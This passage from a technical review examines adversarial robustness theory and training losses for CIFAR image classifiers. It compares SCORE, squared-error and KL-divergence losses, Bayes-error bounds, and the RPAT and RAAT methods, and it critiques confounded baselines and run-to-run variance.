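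Some researchers treat human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) does so on the grounds that small perturbations do not affect human perception. That premise now looks doubtful for a few percent of the tiny CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255.

The paradox that Pang and colleagues describe requires the true label probabilities to vary within the perturbation set, and images that lose a quarter of their correct human labels under attack suggest that these probabilities do vary. Pang and colleagues' defence of the usual test requires the hard label to stay the same, but it clearly changes in at least 3% of images. These changes weaken the test only to a limited extent. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, in effect applying the condition of Suggala and colleagues by hand,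 their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, still far below its clean accuracy of 93.68%.

Label changes can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the weaker ten-step attack used in training, but the network would still be trained to label it "horse". This is the label noise that Dong and colleagues described, although we can't tell from one image how common it is.

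### A bound from overlapping classes

The Bayes-error paper puts a much lower ceiling on robust accuracy, 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual budget. The best certified accuracy it reports at that budget is 62.84%, from 2023. Certified accuracy counts only images for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation, so it can't exceed true robust accuracy.

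The calculation needs a probability for every possible image, which the paper gets from kernel density estimation. This method puts a smooth bump around each training image and adds up the bumps of each class. The calculation then

1. blurs each class by averaging its density over the perturbation set;
2. gives every point the label of the class that is now most probable there;
3. counts every point within the budget of a boundary between labels as an unavoidable error;
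4. adds the ordinary chance of error at all other points.

The ceiling is 100% minus these errors. On Moons, a simple two-dimensional dataset with known true densities, the ceiling is 85.72%, and certified training reached 84.24%.

The formula is not always a valid upper bound. For the two equally common Gaussian classes of Dobriban and colleagues, with a budget of half a standard deviation, it gives a bound of 68.4%, but the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is 69.1%. The bound is too low because the formula counts errors on the blurred data, where the classes overlap more than in the real data.

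For photographs, the width of the bumps matters more. No two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are closer than 0.212. If each bump ended 0.09 from its image in every colour value, the classes would not overlap even after blurring, and the ceiling would be 100%. Wider bumps make the classes overlap and lower the ceiling. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the data do little to determine the right width, so a ceiling of 67.49% may reflect the density estimate more than the photographs.

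The ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, so a network that is 73.71% robust at 8/255 is at least as robust at 2/255. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, but the ceiling could hold only if AutoAttack missed successful perturbations on at least 6% of test images. That is possible in principle, but a tailored attack lowered the second-ranked network on RobustBench by only two points.

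The Bayes-error paper also tries a stricter definition, in which a classifier fails at an input if it misclassifies any labelled neighbour in the perturbation set. On Moons, accuracy under this definition falls from 84.24% to less than $10^{-7}$ as the sample grows. Where classes overlap, a large enough sample always contains a neighbour with the less probable label, which even the Bayes classifier misclassifies. SCORE avoids this problem because it compares predictions with label probabilities rather than individual labels.

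### Images that never occur

SCORE has a problem of its own, which the human studies bring out. Its target at a perturbed image $x'$ is

$$p_d(y|x') = \frac{p_d(x', y)}{p_d(x')}.$$

If $x'$ never occurs in the data, the numerator and the denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. Attacked photographs may well never occur in the data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial examples might never arise naturally, and that people can agree on a label for an image that has zero probability in the data. Camera noise may give every image some tiny probability, which would make the ratio well defined, but no one could determine its value from a dataset.

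In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They define the in-manifold adversarial risk as the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation along the surface produces a wrong answer, and the normal adversarial risk as the share for which an allowed perturbation at right angles to the surface does. The true label probabilities exist only on the surface, so SCORE has a target for perturbations along the surface but none for those at right angles to it.

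For small budgets, they prove that

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon) \le R_{\text{std}} + R^{\text{nor}}_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon) + R^{\text{in}}_{\text{adv}}(2\epsilon) + \text{NNR}(\epsilon).$$

The left side is the conventional robust error, and $R_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary error. The last term, the nearby-normal risk, covers inputs that are safe in both directions but close to a point that is vulnerable in the normal direction. If the normal risk is zero, this term is also zero.

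The extra term can account for nearly all of the conventional robust error. In the paper's example, the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and every point has label 1. The classifier predicts 1 everywhere on the segment, and its decision boundary runs alongside, mostly at a distance of 1. At $n$ evenly spaced narrow notches, which together cover $1/n$ of the segment, the boundary dips to within $\epsilon/2$ of it. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=20$, the ordinary error and the in-manifold risk are zero and the normal risk is 5%. The conventional robust error is 100%, because from any point the attacker can move diagonally and cross the boundary at the nearest notch.

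What SCORE makes of this classifier depends on the label that someone chooses to assign off the segment. The table gives the 0-1 version.

| Convention for images that never occur | Where it appears | Inputs with an error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the perturbation set | The stricter definition in the Bayes-error paper | 0% |
| Use the label of the nearest natural image | Chowdhury and Urner | 100% |
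| Smooth the data until every image has some probability | The density estimate in the Bayes-error paper | 100% |
| Ask people | Tramèr and colleagues | Depends on what the images look like |

Leaving these images out makes SCORE useless as a measure of security, because a network that an attacker can fool on every input gets a perfect score. Using the nearest natural image can turn SCORE back into the conventional robust error. This happens if natural images are isolated from one another, as the CIFAR-10 samples are, because the nearest one to $x'$ is then usually $x$ itself. Asking people to label the images keeps SCORE distinct from that error, but some perturbed images show nothing a person could name, and a developer would need new human judgements throughout training as the attacker changes the images.

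The bounds that Pang and colleagues proved hold for any label distribution assigned to these images, because the triangle inequality holds wherever the distributions come from. The quantity $C$, which measures how far the true distribution moves within the perturbation set, depends on which distribution is assigned. For isolated natural images, $C$ is zero under the nearest-image convention, so the conventional error introduces no distortion. If the labels come from human judgement, $C$ is positive on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but nobody has measured it.

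## Does changing the loss narrow the gap in practice?

PGD-AT has the same best predictions whether it uses squared error or KL divergence, so swapping one for the other does not remove the mismatch that Pang and colleagues describe. Any accuracy gain from the swap must come from how networks learn from a limited set of images. Pang and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives about 95% clean accuracy and adversarial training of a small network gives about 82%.

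### Eight losses with one training method

Pang and colleagues trained a ressNet-18 using PGD-AT with each of eight losses at three learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights. They measured robust accuracy with a ten-step PGD attack. For each loss, the table gives the result at the learning rate with the highest sum of clean and robust accuracy.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
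|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | 65.65% | 46.36% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 68.50% | 46.49% |
| $\ell_1$ distance | 70.02% | 47.76% |
| $\ell_2$ distance | 77.98% | 52.74% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 81.27% | 51.85% |
| Squared $\ell_1$ distance | 81.49% | 52.00% |
| KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.02% |
| Squared error | 83.38% | 54.01% |

Theorem 1 applies directly to the four plain distances, but they have the lowest clean accuracy. The theory does not predict the order of the other four losses either. Theorem 2 covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared $\ell_1$ distance, but both did worse than KL divergence on clean and robust accuracy, even though the squared $\ell_1$ distance has a tighter bound on SCORE. Only squared error did better than KL divergence, by 0.6 points of clean accuracy and one point of robust accuracy. That lead is small, since changing the learning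 rate alone moved the robust accuracy of KL divergence by up to 5.6 points.

### Repeated runs under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues then compared KL divergence with squared error under AutoAttack. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for KL divergence and 0.05 for squared error, and set $\beta=6$ in TRADES for both. In some runs they also clipped the loss values at 0.4 for PGD-AT and 0.3 for TRADES. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs of each configuration.

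| Training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | KL divergence | 82.46 ± 0.41 | 48.39 ± 0.14 |
| PGD-AT | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14 | 49.41 ± 0.27 |
| PGD-AT | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16 | 49.63 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 ± 0.12 | 49.14 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05 | 49.44 ± 0.35 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14 | 49.57 ± 0.28 |

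With PGD-AT, squared error raised robust accuracy by about one point. Clean accuracy changed by less than the standard deviation of the KL runs. With TRADES, squared error raised clean accuracy by two points and robust accuracy by less than half a point. Clipping added at most 0.7 points to clean or robust accuracy.

Switching to squared error requires no extra computation, so a developer has good reason to do it. But TRADES with KL divergence has about 13 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, and squared error recovers only about two of those points. In PGD-AT, which minimises the conventional robust error directly, squared error recovers almost none of the 12 points lost.

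That pattern doesn't fit the explanation well. If the conventional error were distorting decisions and squared error corrected this, clean accuracy should improve in PGD-AT, where every prediction has to match a label fixed at the original image. But it improved in TRADES, which already allows some variation. The ideal predictions don't explain the improvement in TRADES either, since in the two-point example they are almost the same with either loss.

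### A different explanation for the gain

Squared error gives less weight than KL divergence to images that the network gets badly wrong. Suppose there are two classes. If the network raises the probability of the labelled class from 5% to 10%, cross-entropy falls by 0.69. If it raises the probability from 50% to 55%, cross-entropy falls by 0.095, so the first improvement counts about seven times as much as the second. Squared error falls by 0.185 in the first case and 0.095 in the second, so the first improvement counts only about twice as much.

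Squared error could help for either of two reasons. If many perturbed images carry wrong labels, as Dong and colleagues argued, a loss that puts less weight on fitting them will do less damage. Squared error would then reduce the harm from the mismatch that SCORE describes without removing it. But a network may also waste capacity on images it can't learn, even if their labels are right, in which case the gain would have nothing to do with how robust error is defined. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

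### A million generated images

The results that put SCORE near the top of RobustBench came from larger networks and more data. Pang and colleagues took their KL baseline from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which added a million synthetic images to CIFAR-10. The images came from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The baseline network was a WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, trained with the TRADES objective.

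Pang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with squared error and reported 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy at $\beta=4$, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for the baseline. At $\beta=3$, they reported 88.61% and 61.04%. They cited these figures as evidence that replacing the loss and using a fairly small $\beta$ can significantly improve clean accuracy.

However, two things changed at once. Lowering $\beta$ in TRADES tends to raise clean accuracy whatever the loss. Rebuffi and colleagues do not give their value of $\beta$ in the main text, and Pang and colleagues report no KL run at $\beta=3$ or $\beta=4$ on this network. They did vary $\beta$ with squared error, averaging over repeated runs:

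| Loss | $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (baseline) | Not stated | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| Squared error | 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| Squared error | 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| Squared error | 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| Squared error | 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| Squared error | 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

The published example settings for a KL baseline use $\beta=5$. If the baseline used that value, switching to squared error raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, and then lowering $\beta$ to 3 added 1.4. If the baseline used $\beta=6$, the switch added 0.7 points and the lower $\beta$ added 2.0. So the lower $\beta$ accounts for between half and three-quarters of the gain in clean accuracy at $\beta=3$.

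With squared error, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 2 reduced robust accuracy by only 0.65 points and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points. This trade-off is much milder than the one Zhang and colleagues measured on a ResNet-18, where clean accuracy fell by about a point for each point gained in robust accuracy. But Pang and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to large models and generated data. KL divergence might have benefited from a lower $\beta$ in the same way, but testing this would require a KL run at both values.

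The comparison has other differences too, in both directions:

- The KL baseline trained for 800 passes through the data with 1,024 images per update, and the squared-error networks for 400 passes with 512. Pang and colleagues expected longer training to improve their results further.
- Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better on a validation set.
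- The example settings for the KL baseline include label smoothing, which moves a tenth of each label's probability from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes. Those for squared error do not.
- The 61.51% at $\beta=4$ is higher than the 61.11% average of the repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27.

These differences matter because the lead in robust accuracy is small. The average lead of squared error over the baseline at $\beta=4$ is 0.38 points. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten copies of the same network without generated data, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

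Rebuffi and colleagues got a stronger KL baseline by adding CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with part of another. Pang and colleagues left CutMix out because they found that its benefit may depend on how the software divides the work between processors. The comparison below, for the larger WideResNet-70-16, includes CutMix.

| Training on a million generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
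|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| KL divergence with CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Squared error, $\beta=4$ | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| Squared error, $\beta=3$ | 89.01% | 63.35% |

KL divergence with CutMix has the same clean accuracy as squared error at $\beta=4$ and slightly higher robust accuracy. A developer could therefore reach the same clean accuracy by adding CutMix instead of changing the loss. This doesn't show that KL divergence is the better loss, because squared error might also improve with CutMix.

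The largest gains were on CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. At $\beta=3$, squared error raised the clean accuracy of the smaller network from 59.18% to 63.66% and that of the larger one from 60.46% to 65.56%. Robust accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the smaller network and fell by 0.4 on the larger one. The larger gains in clean accuracy fit the theory, because Pang and colleagues expect the true probabilities to vary more within the perturbation sets of complex datasets. But $\beta$ also has a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where lowering it from 4 to 3 raised average clean accuracy by 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10 with a limit on the total distance, the gains were at most 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

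### Gradient masking and the remaining gap

In gradient masking, a defence looks robust only because it gives attackers useless gradients. Squared error might cause this, because its gradient shrinks faster than that of cross-entropy when a network is very confident.

Pang and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running a 40-step PGD attack, with five restarts, on their squared-error networks at budgets from 0 to 255/255, where the attacker can turn any image into any other. Accuracy fell to zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as it should if the gradients are usable. A network can pass this check and still mask its gradients at small budgets, so the AutoAttack results are better evidence. In PGD-AT, squared error beat KL divergence by one point under both the ten-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. If masking had produced this lead, AutoAttack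 should have reduced it.

The gain therefore appears to be real, but the trade-off remains. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, squared error reached its highest clean accuracy, 89.28%, at $\beta=2$. That is about six points below ordinary training, and robust accuracy at that setting was 29 points below clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the remaining trade-off and point to insufficient training data.

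Later gains on the leaderboard came mostly from data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), three of whom were in the SCORE group, used a newer image generator. Robust accuracy reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons above, squared error raised robust accuracy by at most 1.24 points. The current leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues, also relies on generated images and uses the ordinary TRADES objective.

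### A better KL loss

KL divergence can be improved. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* that it is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy. This squared error applies to logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, so it differs from the one that Pang and colleagues used.

Let $p$ be the prediction at the original image and $p'$ the prediction at the perturbed one. Let $\Delta_{jk}$ be the difference between the logits of classes $j$ and $k$ at the original image, and $\Delta'_{jk}$ the same difference at the perturbed image. A bar marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. For $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p')$, the penalty in TRADES, the slides for *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* give a formula that amounts to

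$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}\bar p_j\,\bar p_k\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\bar\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2\;-\;\sum_j\bar p_j\ln p'_j,$$

with an adjustable weight on each part. With both weights at 1, the formula has the same gradients as KL divergence. The squared error moves only the prediction at the original image towards the perturbed one, and the cross-entropy moves only the prediction at the perturbed image towards the original one.

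The split shows an imbalance. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class 99% probability at the original image and 60% under attack. The weight $p_jp_k$ is $0.99\times0.01$, or about 0.01, so the squared error has little effect. The gradient on the log-odds is about 0.04 at the original image and 0.39 at the perturbed one, roughly nine times as large. If the network gave the right class 60% at the original image, the weight would be 0.24.

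Cui and colleagues let the squared error move both predictions. They also replaced the weights from a single image's prediction, which may be biased, with weights from the average prediction for its class. They reported the best result so far on the AutoAttack benchmark.

This improvement does not depend on redefining robust error. Both parts of the new loss are still lowest when the predictions at the original and perturbed images are identical, which is the local invariance that SCORE was meant to replace. So the details of a loss can affect accuracy even when the ideal prediction stays the same, and this may also explain the gain from squared error.

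### Predictions that change gradually

Two newer training methods come closer to the argument behind SCORE, because their stated aim is to let a network's response vary inside $B(x)$. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) begins with an experiment that measures how far perturbing an image moves a network's logits. It compares images that the network misclassified because of the perturbation with images that it still classified correctly.

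In an ordinary ResNet-18 under random perturbations, the logits moved more on the failures than on the successes, as expected. In a network trained with PGD-AT and attacked with 20-step PGD, they moved less on the failures. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training learns the failures too well, teaching the network to ignore perturbations as noise when it could have used the information in them to place its decision boundary better.

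The measurement also has a simpler possible explanation. Images that a network classifies with a wide margin can have large logits, which can change a lot without changing the predicted class. Images with a narrow margin are misclassified after a small change in the logits. Sorting images by whether the attack succeeded would then produce the same pattern even if the network had not over-learned anything.

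Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a term to the usual loss. Let $x'$ be the attacked image, $z$ the logits and $\tilde x$ a point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x$ to $x'$. The added term is the squared difference between

$$\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}.$$

It is zero when the logits change at a constant rate along the line from $x$ to $x'$. At the default $\alpha=0.5$, the logits at the midpoint have to be halfway between those at the two ends.

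This differs from the local equivariance of Pang and colleagues because the term doesn't use the true probabilities, and the rest of the loss still compares the prediction at $x'$ with the label of $x$. A network whose logits don't change has a penalty of zero, so the model that predicts 0.75 everywhere in the two-point example would still be optimal for PGD-AT with the added term. If the true log-odds follow a curve between $x$ and $x'$, a network that reproduced them exactly would have a positive penalty, although its SCORE would be zero.

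Wang and Liu added the term to four existing methods: PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. MART adds a penalty on changes in prediction for misclassified images, and Consistency-AT encourages similar predictions on attacked versions of two differently altered copies of an image. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack without and with the term, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
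|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 | 56.56 → 58.22 | 25.02 → 24.88 |
| TRADES | 79.67 → 80.02 | 47.62 → 47.47 | 55.39 → 57.50 | 24.51 → 25.05 |
| MART | 77.93 → 75.44 | 46.70 → 47.03 | 49.83 → 50.72 | 25.00 → 25.34 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 → 84.12 | 47.72 → 48.98 | 58.53 → 60.33 | 25.39 → 26.31 |

Most of the figures improved, by up to about two points, and clean accuracy rose more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But with MART on CIFAR-10, the term lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised both clean and robust accuracy with all four methods, and clean accuracy rose by up to 3.2 points.

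They also combined the term with ReBAT, a recent method that averages a network's weights during training and limits the imbalance between the network and the attacker. On a WideResNet-34-10, this raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. Plain weight averaging with PGD-AT had higher clean accuracy, at 87.66%, but lower robust accuracy, at 52.65%. The combination had the best average of the two accuracies among the methods they compared.

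In one ablation (an experiment that changes one component at a time), they computed the added term with squared error, KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and cosine similarity, and the choice made no significant difference. They took this as a sign that the benefit comes from the idea behind the term, not from how the difference is measured. The ablation varied only the added term, so it does not compare squared error with KL divergence in the main loss.

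### Smaller perturbations near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar aim through a different experiment in *Robust Alignment*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and selected the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations on these boundary images to a tenth of the usual budget, or to zero, hardly changed robust accuracy, and an appropriate reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images lowered robust accuracy considerably.

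They concluded that the network learns nothing useful from full perturbations of boundary images, and that these perturbations only complicate its decision boundary. A simpler explanation also fits. If an attack of 0.8/255 makes the network misclassify an image, an attack of 8/255 very likely will too, so training on the stronger attack may not improve robustness on such images and may still reduce clean accuracy.

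The experiment resembles Chowdhury and Urner's proposal to vary the budget from input to input. But they set the budget by the distance to the true decision boundary, while here it depends on the distance to the network's own boundary, which may be in the wrong place. For example, a photograph of an obvious cat can be a boundary image only because the network has learned cats badly.

Wang and colleagues state a goal close to that of SCORE. They argue that a robust model's decision must stay constant within the perturbation budget, while its internal response should change in proportion to the perturbation at every layer. They do not train for this goal directly. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), reduces the perturbations on boundary images and adds a regulariser. To compute the regulariser, they alter an image in two ways, attack both copies and blend the attacked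 copies in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. They then train the model to match its prediction on the blend to the same blend of its predictions on the two copies before the attack.

If $\lambda=1$, only one copy is left, and the regulariser compares the network's predictions on that copy with and without the attack, as TRADES does. As written, the regulariser therefore still penalises the network for changing its prediction under attack, contrary to the stated philosophy.

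The theoretical argument for the method is more about data than about how robust error is defined. It shows that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples, for $d$ features, can close the gap between standard and robust learning. In practice, methods of this kind use altered copies of the training images instead of new unlabelled images. These copies are not independent examples, so the theorem does not guarantee the same benefit.

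The table compares RAAT with its starting points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-AT | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| PreActResNet-18 | RAAT combined with ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |

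Clean and robust accuracy both rose, but the clean gains are below one point, and the clean gain on the WideResNet is well within the standard deviation of 0.23. A second version, which builds on MART, shows the trade-off again. On the WideResNet, its robust accuracy was 52.10%, 0.3 points above RAAT's, but its clean accuracy was 82.80%, 4.7 points below RAAT's.

### Differences between laboratories

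Gains of this size are hard to compare across papers because the baselines differ by as much. Pang and colleagues and Wang and Liu both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Pang and colleagues measured 48.39% robust accuracy, and Wang and Liu measured 46.74%. Pang and colleagues' unmodified KL baseline is therefore more robust than PGD-AT with the RPAT term (48.00%) and than RAAT (47.94%), although its clean accuracy is about a point lower. For TRADES, the two baselines differ by 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy, while clipped squared error gained 2.3 and 0.4 points.

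Results for the same method can also shift between papers. Wang and Liu reported 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy for RPAT combined with ReBAT on a PreActResNet-18. *Robust Alignment* lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75% on the same network, only 0.18 and 0.03 points above ReBAT alone.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper includes SCORE in its comparisons or replaces KL divergence with squared error in the main loss. The ablations in *Robust Alignment* cover its two ideas separately, the range of images that count as boundary images and the weight of the regulariser. A direct test of the original claim would train the same network with each loss at every value of $\beta$, using the same data, schedule and label smoothing, and report several runs of each.
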